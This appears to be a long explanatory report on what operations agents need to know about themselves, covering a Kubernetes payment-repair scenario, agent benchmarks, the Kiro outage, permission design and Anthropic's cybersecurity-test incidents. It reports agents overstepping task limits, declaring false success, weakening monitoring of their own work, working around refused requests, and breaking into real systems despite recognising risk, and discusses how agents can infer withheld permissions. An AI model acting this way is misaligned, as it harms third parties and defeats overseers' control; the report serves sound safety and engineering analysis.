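*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) treats embedding in two steps, first with agents that share storage with their environment and then with agents whose every computation the environment performs. Even shared storage can cause errors. Suppose a server has 16 GB of memory, with one job using 9 GB and the agent's own process, W, using 6 GB. An agent that leaves itself out of its world model subtracts 9 from 16, predicts that 7 GB are free, and starts a task that needs 4 GB. The task fails because only 1 GB is free.

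This prediction is easy to fix by adding W to the agent's list of processes. The agent then subtracts 9 and 6 from 16, gets 1, and doesn't start the task. It can treat W like any other process. It doesn't need a notion of "me" to do the sum, just as it doesn't need to know who owns the 9 GB job.

Running an ordinary command is the best way for the agent to find out how much memory is free now, and it doesn't require the list. This fits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's well-known remark, which Richens and colleagues recall, that the world is its own best model. But the agent still has to predict how much memory will be free later. Suppose the 9 GB job ends at midnight and the agent wants to schedule another 9 GB task for then. The current reading of 1 GB doesn't show whether the task will fit. The agent has to work out that 10 GB will be free if W stays at 6 GB, but only 8 GB if W grows by 2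 GB by then. It can still treat all this as ordinary information about W.

Alternatively, the agent could start the task and see whether it fails. Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulation inferior because it can correct an error only after the error has occurred. For example, when a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but normally the nerves in its skin detect cold air first, and the body reacts before the blood cools. On a server, the error may be minor or serious, since some operating systems respond to a shortage of memory by killing a running program, which could be the 9 GB job.

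Suppose now that the 4 GB task is urgent. The agent has several ways of making room for it.

| Action | Free memory afterwards | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the job to end | 10 GB | The task starts late |
| Stop the job | 10 GB | Somebody loses the job's results |
| Stop W | 7 GB | The agent stops and the task never starts |
| Shrink W to 3 GB | 4 GB | The agent has less material at hand |

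In this example of the anvil problem, stopping W may well look best to an agent that doesn't know it is W, because that frees more than enough memory at once and, as far as the agent can tell, harms nobody.

Shrinking W is the better choice, but to do it the agent has to realise that W is large because of what the agent itself is keeping in memory, and then keep less. This takes self-locating knowledge, unless engineers have built a substitute. A list of protected processes would stop the agent from shutting down W, and a ready-made command that shrinks W to 3 GB would let the agent treat W like any other program, but the engineers would have to foresee the need for both.

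Giving the agent such knowledge creates a risk. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that agents which take their own vulnerability and resource limits into account will act to protect themselves and to get more resources, even if nobody intended this. On the server, such an agent might stop the 9 GB job to make room for itself, or try to prevent a person from stopping W. Self-omission would have to go quite far to rule this out, because an agent that knows only that the task gets done as long as W is running already has a reason to protect W, whether or not it knows that it is W.

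### How detailed a self-model can and must be

No agent can have a complete model of itself. To predict exactly what W will do next by simulating it, the agent would have to simulate everything W is doing, including running the simulation itself. The simulation would therefore have to contain another simulation of W, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. The agent would also run out of memory, because an exact copy of everything in W would take up all 6 GB of W's memory, leaving no room for a model of the 9 GB job or anything else. As Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Two agents that each simulate the other to predict its actions get into a similar endless loop.

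An agent can know its own program, because a program can contain a complete copy of its own code. But the agent can't, in general, run that code to the end to learn what it will decide before it decides.

An agent that already knows what it will decide could have trouble making the decision. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. A common way to evaluate an action is to calculate what to expect if the agent takes it, which involves dividing by the probability that the agent takes it. If the agent is already certain that it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is zero, and the calculation requires dividing zero by zero. An agent that compares its options this way has to remain slightly uncertain about what it will do.

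Practical work rarely calls for a detailed self-model. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people visiting a new city may plan their driving route but don't plan their steps. World models in general need not capture every aspect of the environment, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). On the server, a rough estimate of W's memory use is enough. The job uses 9 GB and the task needs 4, so the agent should hold off if W uses more than 3. It makes the same correct decision whether it believes that W uses 4 GB or 7. For a longer plan, such as a whole night of work, the agent must also know roughly how fast W grows.

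It is also hard to prevent an agent from forming such a small self-model. If the server's operators remove W from the list of processes, but the agent can still see that the server has 16 GB, that the job uses 9 GB and that 1 GB is free, it can subtract to find that something else is using 6 GB.

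## Software operations: following one repair job step by step

The agent on the server with 16 GB of memory needed one fact about its own process to make one decision. A repair job involves dozens of decisions, which depend on different facts about the agent.

Suppose an online shop runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs on a group of machines, called a cluster, and restarts programs that fail. The programs run in pods, the smallest units that Kubernetes starts and stops. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical incident. A new release of the payment service never discards objects from its cache. As memory fills up, the service pauses more often to clear space, payments slow down, and the checkout service repeats requests that took too long. The repeated requests add traffic and slow everything further,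 until the shop misses its target for response times.

An agent receives the alert at 14:00 and has an hour to fix the fault. Its commands run under an account named repair-3, and it works in its own pod inside the cluster it has to repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness in much the same setup, on 20 tasks with faults planted in a running application. The 3,000 trials give a good idea of where such jobs go wrong.

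### Reading the alerts and finding the cause

The alert is about slow checkouts, but the fault lies in the payment service. The agent traces the delays to that service by reading logs (lines of text that programs write as they run), measurements such as memory use, and the list of recent releases. At first, none of this information is about the agent itself.

Zhao and colleagues point out that an operator's actions alter both the system and the evidence for later decisions. If the agent restarts a payment pod at 14:06 to see whether that helps, the checkout service will log a burst of refused connections at the same time. If the agent reads these log lines at 14:15 and doesn't connect them with the restart, it may look for a network fault that doesn't exist.

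To avoid this mistake, the agent only has to know that a pod restarted at 14:06 and that restarts cause refused connections. Who restarted the pod matters more when the agent is working out why it restarted. A restart is a symptom unless somebody did it on purpose, so an agent that doesn't recognise its own restart may count it as a symptom.

How long the agent should keep investigating depends on how much time and how many tokens it has left. Suppose that rolling back (returning the payment service to its previous version) takes 5 minutes, and reading the new code to confirm the cause takes 25. With 50 minutes left, the agent should read the code first, because a needless rollback would also remove the release's other changes. With 15 minutes left, it should roll back at once. The agent needs only a clock and the deadline to make this decision, and the deadline is a fact about the job. A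 limit on tokens (words or parts of words) is more clearly a fact about the agent, because everything the agent reads uses some of them. The agents in Fu and colleagues' trials used an average of 4 million tokens per trial.

In 325 trials, the agent used up its hour or its permitted number of steps before declaring the repair finished. The system was working again in 8 of these. The other 317 make up about a sixth of all failures, and for the two GPT-6 models the share was between a quarter and a third. Fu and colleagues say their agents mostly got occasional time signals and had no clock, and they recommend adding one. A clock wouldn't have prevented all of these failures, since Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also ran out of time often and Fu and colleagues attribute this to its provider.

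### Which account the agent uses, and what it may do

Before changing anything, the agent should check whether it has permission to. Human administrators need to check this too, and ordinary tools let them do it. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the command "aws sts get-caller-identity" prints the account number and the name of the user or role whose credentials it used. The command requires no permission and works even if an administrator has set a rule against it, because a refusal would contain the same information. In Kubernetes, "kubectl auth can-i delete pods" prints "yes" or "no" depending on whether the current account can delete pods, and another form of the command lists everything the account can do.

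The agent can run the "can I" command without self-locating knowledge, despite its wording. As with deploy-7, the harness supplies the account, so the answer is correct even if the agent doesn't know the account's name. An administrator can add an option to ask the same question in the third person, about somebody else's account.

Other rules name the account they apply to. If the shop's handbook says that repair-3 must leave the payment database alone, an agent can apply the rule only if it knows that it works as repair-3, unless somebody copies the rule into its instructions.

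The command also covers only the cluster's access rules, and people may want an agent to do less than those rules allow. In 448 of the 1,948 failures in Fu and colleagues' trials, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change. Most often the setting belonged to a different part of the system from the fault. The cluster accepted these changes, so "can-i" would presumably have printed "yes". Fu and colleagues hid their checks from the agents, which had to judge how far to go. They also cite a study in which coding agents with incomplete instructions overstepped a limit on their actions in 56 to 68% of runs.

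*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) compares the language model to a user the operating system doesn't trust, and the software around the model to the core of the operating system, which decides what each user gets. That software's checks, like the credential broker's, work regardless of what the agent knows. Knowing its limits mainly helps the agent plan. If repair-3 can't roll back releases, the agent should ask a person at 14:20 rather than discover the problem at 14:50, when ten minutes remain.

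### Making the change

Restarting the payment service clears its memory and speeds up payments for a while, but the new release soon fills the memory again. Rolling back the release removes the cause. Once the agent knows it can do either, the only other fact about itself that affects the choice is how much time it has left.

Other repairs do depend on such facts. Suppose the agent has to empty a faulty machine. "kubectl drain" stops the ordinary pods on a machine so that Kubernetes can start replacements elsewhere. If the agent's own pod is among them, the agent stops partway through the repair, and its replacement may have no record of the repair. To prevent this, the agent has to know which pod it is running in, or the engineers have to run it outside the cluster.

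Another copy of the agent may be working on the same fault. The payment fault sets off two alerts, one for payments and one for checkout, and the shop may start an agent for each. The first agent rolls back the payment service. The second sees the payment pods disappear and new ones start, mistakes this for another fault, and adds extra pods or reinstalls the new release. Both agents are right about the shop's software, but the second doesn't know that a repair is already under way.

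Kubernetes offers some protection against such collisions. Each object in the cluster has a version number, and Kubernetes can reject a change based on an outdated version. This keeps the two agents from overwriting each other's work, but it doesn't stop the second from misreading what the first has done. Programs that have to take turns often use a lease, a shared record where one program writes its name and must regularly renew its claim. Each program compares the name in the record with its own and acts only if they match. This very simple form of self-locating knowledge takes only a few lines of code.

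The harness could hold the lease and start an agent only when its turn comes, so that the agent never learns that there are others. But if two agents work at the same time, each must be able to tell its own changes from the other's. If both work as repair-3, the account name won't distinguish them, so each needs its own name.

### Checking the repair and writing it up

According to Zhao and colleagues, the service has recovered only when response times and the queues of waiting requests are back to acceptable levels. The agent's own tests can easily distort these measurements. Suppose it sends 25 test payments a minute, the log shows 40 slow payments a minute, and the shop's limit is 20. If all the test payments were slow, only 15 of the 40 came from customers, which is within the limit. An agent that counts its own payments will conclude that the repair has failed and keep changing things.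 Labelling the test payments would solve the problem, because the agent could then leave them out of the count without knowing who sent them. Fu and colleagues avoid the problem in their grading by stopping the agent before they measure the service.

In 1,638 trials, the agent took every action in the reference solution, but 672 of these trials (41%) still failed. In about half of the failures, the agent declared success too early, for example while a queue was still draining. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes. In 38 trials, for instance, the agent set the number of database connections correctly and then raised it above the allowed maximum.

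At this stage, the agent should know that it changed the number of connections at 14:12 and that the change needs ten minutes to take effect. It can usually read this in its own earlier commands, but on a long job the harness may have replaced them with a summary. If the summary omits the change, the agent will find it in the system's records but won't be able to tell whether it was a deliberate step in its own repair or somebody else's mistake.

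The agent still has work to do after customers can pay again. *InfraBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that manage computing infrastructure, warns that a service may be reachable while the incident record is still open, or while its configuration is still volatile and the next restart could undo the repair. The agent should therefore write down what it found and what it changed. Zhao and colleagues want this record to separate observed facts, each with its source and time, from inferences and their uncertainty.

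The record must also show who did what. This can be in the third person ("repair-3 rolled back the payment service at 14:12"), and software could fill it in, since Kubernetes can log every request with the account that made it. Cleaning up takes more care, because the account's log lists the actions but doesn't show which ones the agent meant to be temporary. If the agent switched on detailed logging at 14:08 and made 300 test payments, someone has to switch the logging off and cancel the payments.

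### How well agents do this work

Two benchmarks are the usual starting points. *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fault into a demonstration application and scores agents separately on detecting, locating, explaining and repairing it. *ITBench* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) offers 102 scenarios that cover security and cloud costs as well as repairs.

The 2026 tests are more demanding. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes faults in hardware and operating systems, and adds harmless disturbances that the agent must tell apart from the real fault. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at once. It calls the agent every two minutes and gives it at most 110 seconds to act.

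| Benchmark | When a repair counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab, Chen and colleagues | Every service is up afterwards | 59%, over all four kinds of problem |
| ITBench, Jha and colleagues | The alert has cleared | 11.4% of the repair scenarios |
| SREGym, Clark and colleagues | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 78.5% of repairs |
| SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues | The service recovers while the fault would otherwise still be active | 41.3 of 100 points, mostly for diagnosis |
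| Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues | The repair survives traffic and a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and stays within the task's limits | 64.3% of trials |

These results are hard to compare because the benchmarks define a repair differently. In the payment incident, a restart would bring every service up and clear the alert for a while, which could satisfy both of the 2025 benchmarks. In 782 of the Incident-Arena failures, the agent's change was in place when the agent declared success but didn't last.

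The models differ too. The best result in Incident-Arena belongs to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. For SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues kept the cost below $8 per run and used only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so the low scores may not show much about how the strongest models would do. The method that repaired the most faults in time was a script of fixed rules with no language model in it. It repaired only 2.4% of them and came second overall. Its programmers had presumably built in whatever information it needed about its own access and timing. With Kimi K2.5, several agents left customers worse off than if nobody had acted, in one case by half.

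More reasoning doesn't seem to help much. Fu and colleagues ran eight of their ten combinations at five levels of reasoning effort, and the share of successful trials rose only from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. This would make sense if the agents lacked information, such as how much time was left or which settings were off limits. But it also fits Fu and colleagues' own explanation, that agents are bad at knowing when to stop. Neither they nor Tian and colleagues compared agents that knew such facts about themselves with agents that didn't, so the failures show which facts could have mattered, but not how many repairs each would have saved.

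### The outage linked to Kiro

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had played a part in a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which was normally required. Employees also described a smaller outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

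Amazon disputes this account. It says the December outage was "user error - specifically misconfigured access controls - not AI", and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, the company blames a misconfigured role and says any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. According to TechTarget, Amazon neither confirms nor denies in the statement that Kiro deleted anything. Amazon says the second outage didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service".

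Both accounts agree that the engineer's access was broader than it should have been. Checking its permissions first probably wouldn't have helped Kiro, because the check would have shown that it could delete the environment. To act differently, Kiro would have needed to know that the engineer's role was broader than anyone intended, or that a change of this size normally takes two people. Amazon itself seems to have missed the problem with the role. The two-person requirement is an ordinary rule, which a tool can follow without any model of itself.

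Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, a safeguard that works regardless of what the tool knows. The outage is therefore good evidence that facts about an agent's access are very useful to the whole system, but weaker evidence that the agent itself must have them. AWS has since moved to separate agents from the people who start them. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), AWS previewed individual identities for agents in December 2026, along with dollar limits on companies' model spending.

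### Why monitoring is part of the job

Designers who want an agent to know nothing about monitoring face a special difficulty in operations, because operators maintain the monitoring too. The application in the payment incident needs software that collects its logs and measurements, and rules that turn them into alerts. Tian and colleagues wrote 44 such rules for their benchmark. The software and the rules both break and need adjusting. An alert that fires every night for no reason needs a higher threshold, and logs that fill a disk need a shorter storage period. If the program that collects the logs uses too much memory, someone has to restart it or give it less to do.

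An agent may also have good reason to leave monitoring broken for a while. In one SREGym problem, one fault prevents a monitoring program from starting while another makes customers' requests fail. Clark and colleagues want to see whether the agent understands that the failing requests are more urgent, since customers don't notice the monitoring fault. To get this right, an agent has to know what the monitoring program does and how much its absence matters.

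The agent's own activity is recorded in the same place. Zhao and colleagues observe that an agent's hypotheses, tool calls and approvals become operational records themselves. An agent that has to find which accounts produce the most log entries may find repair-3 near the top of the list. To do the job, it has to learn that somebody records what repair-3 does, though it need not know that repair-3 is its own account.

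Access rights can limit what an agent does to these records. In Incident-Arena, agents can search logs and measurements but can't alter them. This makes sense for an agent that repairs the payment service, but not for one that repairs the logging. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents on ordinary engineering jobs had weakened monitoring attached to their work, and that the company had no satisfying explanation.

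### Operations tasks that pass the test

An agent can do some operations work without knowing anything about itself. Suppose the shop copies last week's logs to a separate machine and asks an agent to summarise them. Nothing the agent does can change the logs, and none of its commands appear in them. Knowing which account it uses or how many other copies of it are running wouldn't improve the summary. Only its limits on time and length matter, and the harness can handle these by splitting the logs into pieces of a suitable size.

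An agent may also have to diagnose an incident that is already over, which it can't affect. In Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, agents get snapshots of Kubernetes incidents, with alerts, events and a map of the system, and must identify which components contributed to the failure. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) uses written reports of 950 incidents at Microsoft Azure, Google, GitHub and Atlassian. A language model reads each incident's title and a short summary, then predicts the cause and remedy.

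Such tasks don't have the agent try something and see what happens, and a diagnosis alone may not be very useful. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. A person can take over after the diagnosis, and much current work assumes that one will. Of the 22 systems based on language models that Zhao and colleagues examined, 14 only advised a person, six could look things up by themselves, and two could make changes.

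An agent that only looks things up in a live system doesn't quite pass the test, because its searches add load and may leave lines in the logs. The summary of last week's logs would also fail if the shop had used AI agents for repairs that week, because the logs would then be partly about systems of the agent's own kind. If repair-3 was among them, the logs would also be partly about the account the agent may be using.

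## What can be withheld from an operations agent, and what it costs

An engineer who sets up an agent like repair-3, which changes live systems, has to decide how much to tell it about its access and surroundings. The engineer could withhold the network's layout, the credentials (passwords and keys that prove which account is making a request), the rules on what the account can do and which actions need a person's approval, and details of the monitoring. Withholding a detail here means leaving it out of the agent's instructions, its tools and the files it can read, not removing knowledge from the model during training.

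For each detail, the engineer should ask whether the agent needs it to choose well, whether separate software can use it instead, and whether the agent will learn it anyway from ordinary work. Rough answers for the payment repair follow.

| Detail | Does the agent need it? | Can software use it instead? | Does ordinary work reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network layout | Only how the affected services connect | Partly, if tools accept names instead of addresses | Yes, through logs and settings |
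| Credentials | No | Yes, a credential broker can hold them | Only if somebody has left them in a file or log |
| Permission rules | Those that affect its plan | Software can enforce them, but the agent still has to plan around them | Yes, through refusals and successes |
| Approval rules | Yes, when waiting for a person affects the plan | Partly, by passing requests to the right person | Yes, through delays and replies |
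| Monitoring | Only if it repairs or relies on the monitoring | Yes, software can collect and check the records | Partly, where it affects visible results |

The engineer can leave out anything the agent doesn't need and won't discover, and can move a detail into separate software if the software can use it just as well. There is little point in withholding a detail that the agent will soon discover through ordinary work, because the agent will only waste time finding it.

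### Rights, credentials and narrow tools

The agent's rights come first because they determine how much the other details matter. Under the rule of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in a 1975 paper on computer security, each account has only the rights its job requires. If repair-3 has no right to open the customer database, it hardly matters whether the agent knows the database's address. The engineer can work out the necessary rights from records of past repairs, and add a right whenever a legitimate repair fails for lack of it.

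Credentials are the easiest detail to withhold. Seeing a password doesn't help the agent with any step of the payment repair, and a credential broker, like the one that released software for deploy-7, can add the password after the request has left the agent's pod. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the AI company Anthropic similarly asks outside firms that test its unreleased Claude models to keep the keys for reaching the model outside the test environment.

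A broker doesn't protect a password that is also in a settings file the agent can read. This is a common mistake. The security company GitGuardian found 28.65 million new passwords, keys and similar secrets in code published on GitHub in 2025, according to the software blog techtrenches.dev. The engineer should therefore search the agent's files for credentials before starting the agent.

A narrow tool does one thing and accepts only inputs from a fixed list. Suppose the shop has 12 services, and the engineer replaces the agent's command line with three tools, which restart a service, roll it back or show its logs. Each tool accepts only the name of one of the 12 services. The agent can then make 36 requests, few enough for the engineer to think through each one in advance. The tools contain the addresses, the account name and the exact commands, so the agent needs none of them. The agent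 still sees which tools it has, so it knows what it can do, but it learns nothing from them about accounts or roles.

The drawback is that the agent can't do anything the engineer didn't foresee. If the quickest fix for the payment fault is to limit the cache size, and no tool does that, the agent has to ask a person or roll back the whole release.

Narrow tools can hide the network's addresses from the agent, but not how its services connect. To trace slow checkouts to the payment service, the agent has to know that checkout depends on payment, and the logs show this anyway. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that tasks which need a lot of background information expose more private data, while tasks that need little are easier to give to less trusted agents. The engineer could split the repair between two agents. One reads the logs and names the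 faulty service, and the other, which has the tools but not the logs, rolls it back. The second agent then knows very little, but it can't notice if the first agent's diagnosis makes no sense.

### Why withheld rules leak

Suppose the engineer doesn't tell the agent which of eight permissions it has: restarting services, rolling back releases, reading settings, changing memory limits, switching on detailed logging, emptying machines, deleting stored data and creating accounts. The agent either has or lacks each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets. If it tries to restart a service and gets a truthful answer, whether a success or a refusal, it can rule out half of the sets, leaving 128. Testing a second permission leaves 64, and testing all eight leaves one.

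The agent can learn about its permissions through steps it would sensibly take anyway to do its job. While repairing the payment service, it might read the settings, switch on detailed logging, raise the memory limit to gain time, restart the service and then roll back the release. These five steps reduce the 256 possible sets of permissions to 8.

An agent can usually work out real permissions faster than this, because companies grant them in bundles. If the shop uses only four standard roles, two well-chosen answers can be enough to tell which one the agent has. The agent can also guess before it has tried anything. If each permission is granted nine times out of ten, independently of the others, an agent that assumes it has all eight will be right 43% of the time.

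The engineer could make refusals ambiguous, so that "request failed" might mean a missing permission, a misspelt name or a busy server. The agent could not then tell from a single refusal whether it lacked a permission, but every success would still show that it had one. Hiding the approval rules is harder still because, as with the broker for deploy-7, a delay reveals which requests went to a person. If approval takes ten minutes, the engineer would have to delay every request by that long, and six requests would use up the hour the agent has for the repair.

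An operations agent can usually infer facts that matter to its job, even when they are withheld. Those facts affect which actions work, and the agent has to see this to do its job. A password is an exception because the result doesn't depend on which characters it contains. The agent can in principle infer monitoring too, to the extent that monitoring affects the results it sees.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

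The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained every part of the system except the key. Many people know how a cipher system works, and replacing a captured one is slow and expensive, but an army can change a key in minutes. More generally, a system's protection should not depend on the other side not knowing how it works.

For an operations agent, the credentials are like the key to a cipher, since the shop can replace a password at once. The network layout, rules and monitoring are more like the cipher system, because many employees know them and changing them takes weeks. The engineer should therefore choose protections that would still work if the agent knew the layout, rules and monitoring. Keeping the logs on a separate system where the agent's account has no rights meets this standard, but putting a log file in an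 obscure folder on the agent's own machine does not.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require the engineer to tell the agent everything, and hiding a detail may still gain some time. Kerckhoffs was writing about an enemy, and a repair agent may not be one, but an engineer who follows his advice doesn't have to decide whether it is. The principle also counts against relying on self-omission alone, since a system that is safe only because it has no model of itself stops being safe once it forms one.

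The reverse mistake is to tell an agent about a limit and not enforce it. The blog techtrenches.dev describes a coding agent that twice pushed code to a shared repository without asking. The second time, a rule against doing so was written in capital letters in a file the agent read at the start of every session. The agent had permission to push, so the rule was the only safeguard. The blog also cites AGENTIF, a 2025 benchmark from Tsinghua University with 707 instructions for agents, on which the best model followed fewer than 30% of the instructions perfectly. Newer models may do better, but an engineer can't rely on an instruction the way they can rely on a missing permission.

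### What vague errors cost

Suppose the agent tries to roll back the payment service and gets the reply "request failed". The cause could be a missing permission, a misspelt name or a busy server, all equally likely, and checking for each takes 4 minutes. The agent finds the cause after 4 minutes if its first guess is right. Otherwise it needs 8, because the second check either finds the cause or leaves only one possibility. The average is 6 minutes and 40 seconds, so five such errors would take up more than half of the agent's hour.

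A plain error message would avoid this delay. From it, the agent could learn that its account can't roll back the payment service and that it should ask the engineer on call. This reveals one fact about the agent's permissions, which it would have worked out a few minutes later anyway. The message can still leave out the server's internal address, the name of the rule and the list of accounts that can do the rollback, since none of these would help with the repair.

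Not telling an agent its limits causes a different problem, because the agent can't respect a limit that it doesn't know about and can't infer. A stricter cluster would have blocked the off-limits changes that agents made in the trials by Fu and colleagues. But some limits, such as "don't change more than you need to", are hard for software to enforce, and these protect nothing unless somebody states them.

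### Models that believed they were in a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes models that had not been told their limits and had been told something false about their situation. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of one of three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts set no limits on where to look and said that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment, the models could in fact reach the internet.

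The models came to different conclusions about whether their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. In two of these, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early in its run that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, and did not reconsider. An unreleased research model assumed for most of its run that the machines it found were simulated. When it realised that one of them was unrelated to the exercise, it concluded that its target was real and stopped.

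At first, Anthropic mostly blamed the test environment, since the models had acted on a false belief that the prompt had given them. It partly withdrew this explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic now thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 looked one at a time at the results of the commands the model had run, and took 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn this conclusion at only 1% of its steps. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that allowed them to continue.

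Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with small changes to what the models had been told. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system in about 69% of unchanged replays. It already knew the company was real, and adding a record showing that the company had existed for years only lowered the figure to about 67%. Learning that it did not have permission changed its behaviour much more. The figure fell to about 23% when the system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and almost all of those cases involved only reading. It fell to zero when the operator's instructions prohibited access.

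Such statements worked less reliably with Mythos 5. A reminder of which systems belonged to the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. A repair can take hundreds of turns, so the harness should repeat important limits just before the actions they apply to, not only at the start.

A separate test of Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access, also suggests that timing matters. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic replayed one run in which the model targeted a real software developer. Warning the model beforehand that real people could be harmed reduced the share of replays in which it began the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model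 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that the developers were real. The institute found that the model often acknowledged the risk of harm and went on anyway, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

These percentages will not carry over to a shop's repair agent, because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's public products. Anthropic also warns that a model in a replay may misbehave partly because it is continuing earlier misbehaviour. But Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between versions of a replay, and these suggest that an agent oversteps its limits less often when told what they are, but that enforcement is still necessary.

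One limit worth disclosing is when the agent may give up. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to end the task, but the command failed. It tried seven more times and meanwhile broke into a stranger's machine. The research model also lost its target, which had shut down. When Anthropic replayed that run with instructions that the model could end an impossible task without penalty, the model ended the task within four turns every time. The engineer should therefore tell a repair agent how to stop and whom to ask, and check that both work.

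Anthropic has since asked its testers to state in every prompt what is in and out of scope, and to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the claim gives the agent a false picture of its own situation, but the agent can still follow the instruction without knowing whether the network is open.

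### How people decide what to allow

An approval rule depends on a person who reads a request and decides. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how software practitioners make this decision. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 people who used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They then used the findings to design a survey. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

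The respondents' preferences are close to the principle of least privilege. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3% were more willing to grant access with clear bounds. More than half (56.1%) would never give an agent full administrator rights, and 61.7% would never let it see sensitive data.

Only 47.7% of them said that they read individual requests carefully, while 20.6% approved requests by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues also report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its requests, and cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond its task. Requiring approval is therefore a weaker safeguard than withholding a right, and requiring it too often may weaken it further.

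The researchers recruited volunteers through their contacts and social media, and half of the interviewees worked in Sweden. The answers are also self-reported, and few people like to admit that they approve things without reading them, so the true share of careful readers may well be lower.

One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on in some other way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new way respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing an action and ruling out a whole approach. "You can't read the password file" leaves the agent free to get the password elsewhere, whereas "don't do anything that requires my password" does not. The agent can follow the broader rule only if someone tells it the reason for the refusal, or at least its scope.

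### Permissions that change during a task

Most permissions stay the same throughout a job, even if the job becomes riskier. Tomašev and colleagues argue that oversight should adapt to the task, and that irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, need stricter control than drafting an email. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a way to adjust an agent's permissions while it works.

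In Shajari's scheme, a person sets an upper limit on the agent's rights. Software decides how many of these rights the agent currently has, based on evidence that is still valid and fits current conditions. Whenever the agent's rights change, the software raises a version number. Every approval carries the number current when it was given, and a gate in front of the live system rejects approvals with an old number. For example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the number rises to 42. The gate then rejects the order, which needs fresh approval. Shajari has tested the scheme only with a simulated broker and doesn't claim that it would work as well elsewhere.

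For the shop, such a scheme could suspend repair-3's right to delete data whenever the nightly backup has failed. It would also make the agent's inferences about its permissions become outdated sooner, since eight answers from 14:00 may no longer describe its rights at 14:30. However, an agent that doesn't hear about the change will plan a repair around a right it no longer has, and may find out halfway through. Codex's harness avoids this problem by sending the model a message when the user changes its settings.

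### Withhold by default, or disclose and enforce

On one view, the engineer should withhold everything the agent doesn't clearly need. The engineer can always tell the agent more later, but can't easily take a fact back once the agent has written it into its notes. Anyone else who takes control of the agent also gets everything it knows. Where jobs are routine, as with the 12 services and three tools, the agent may lose very little.

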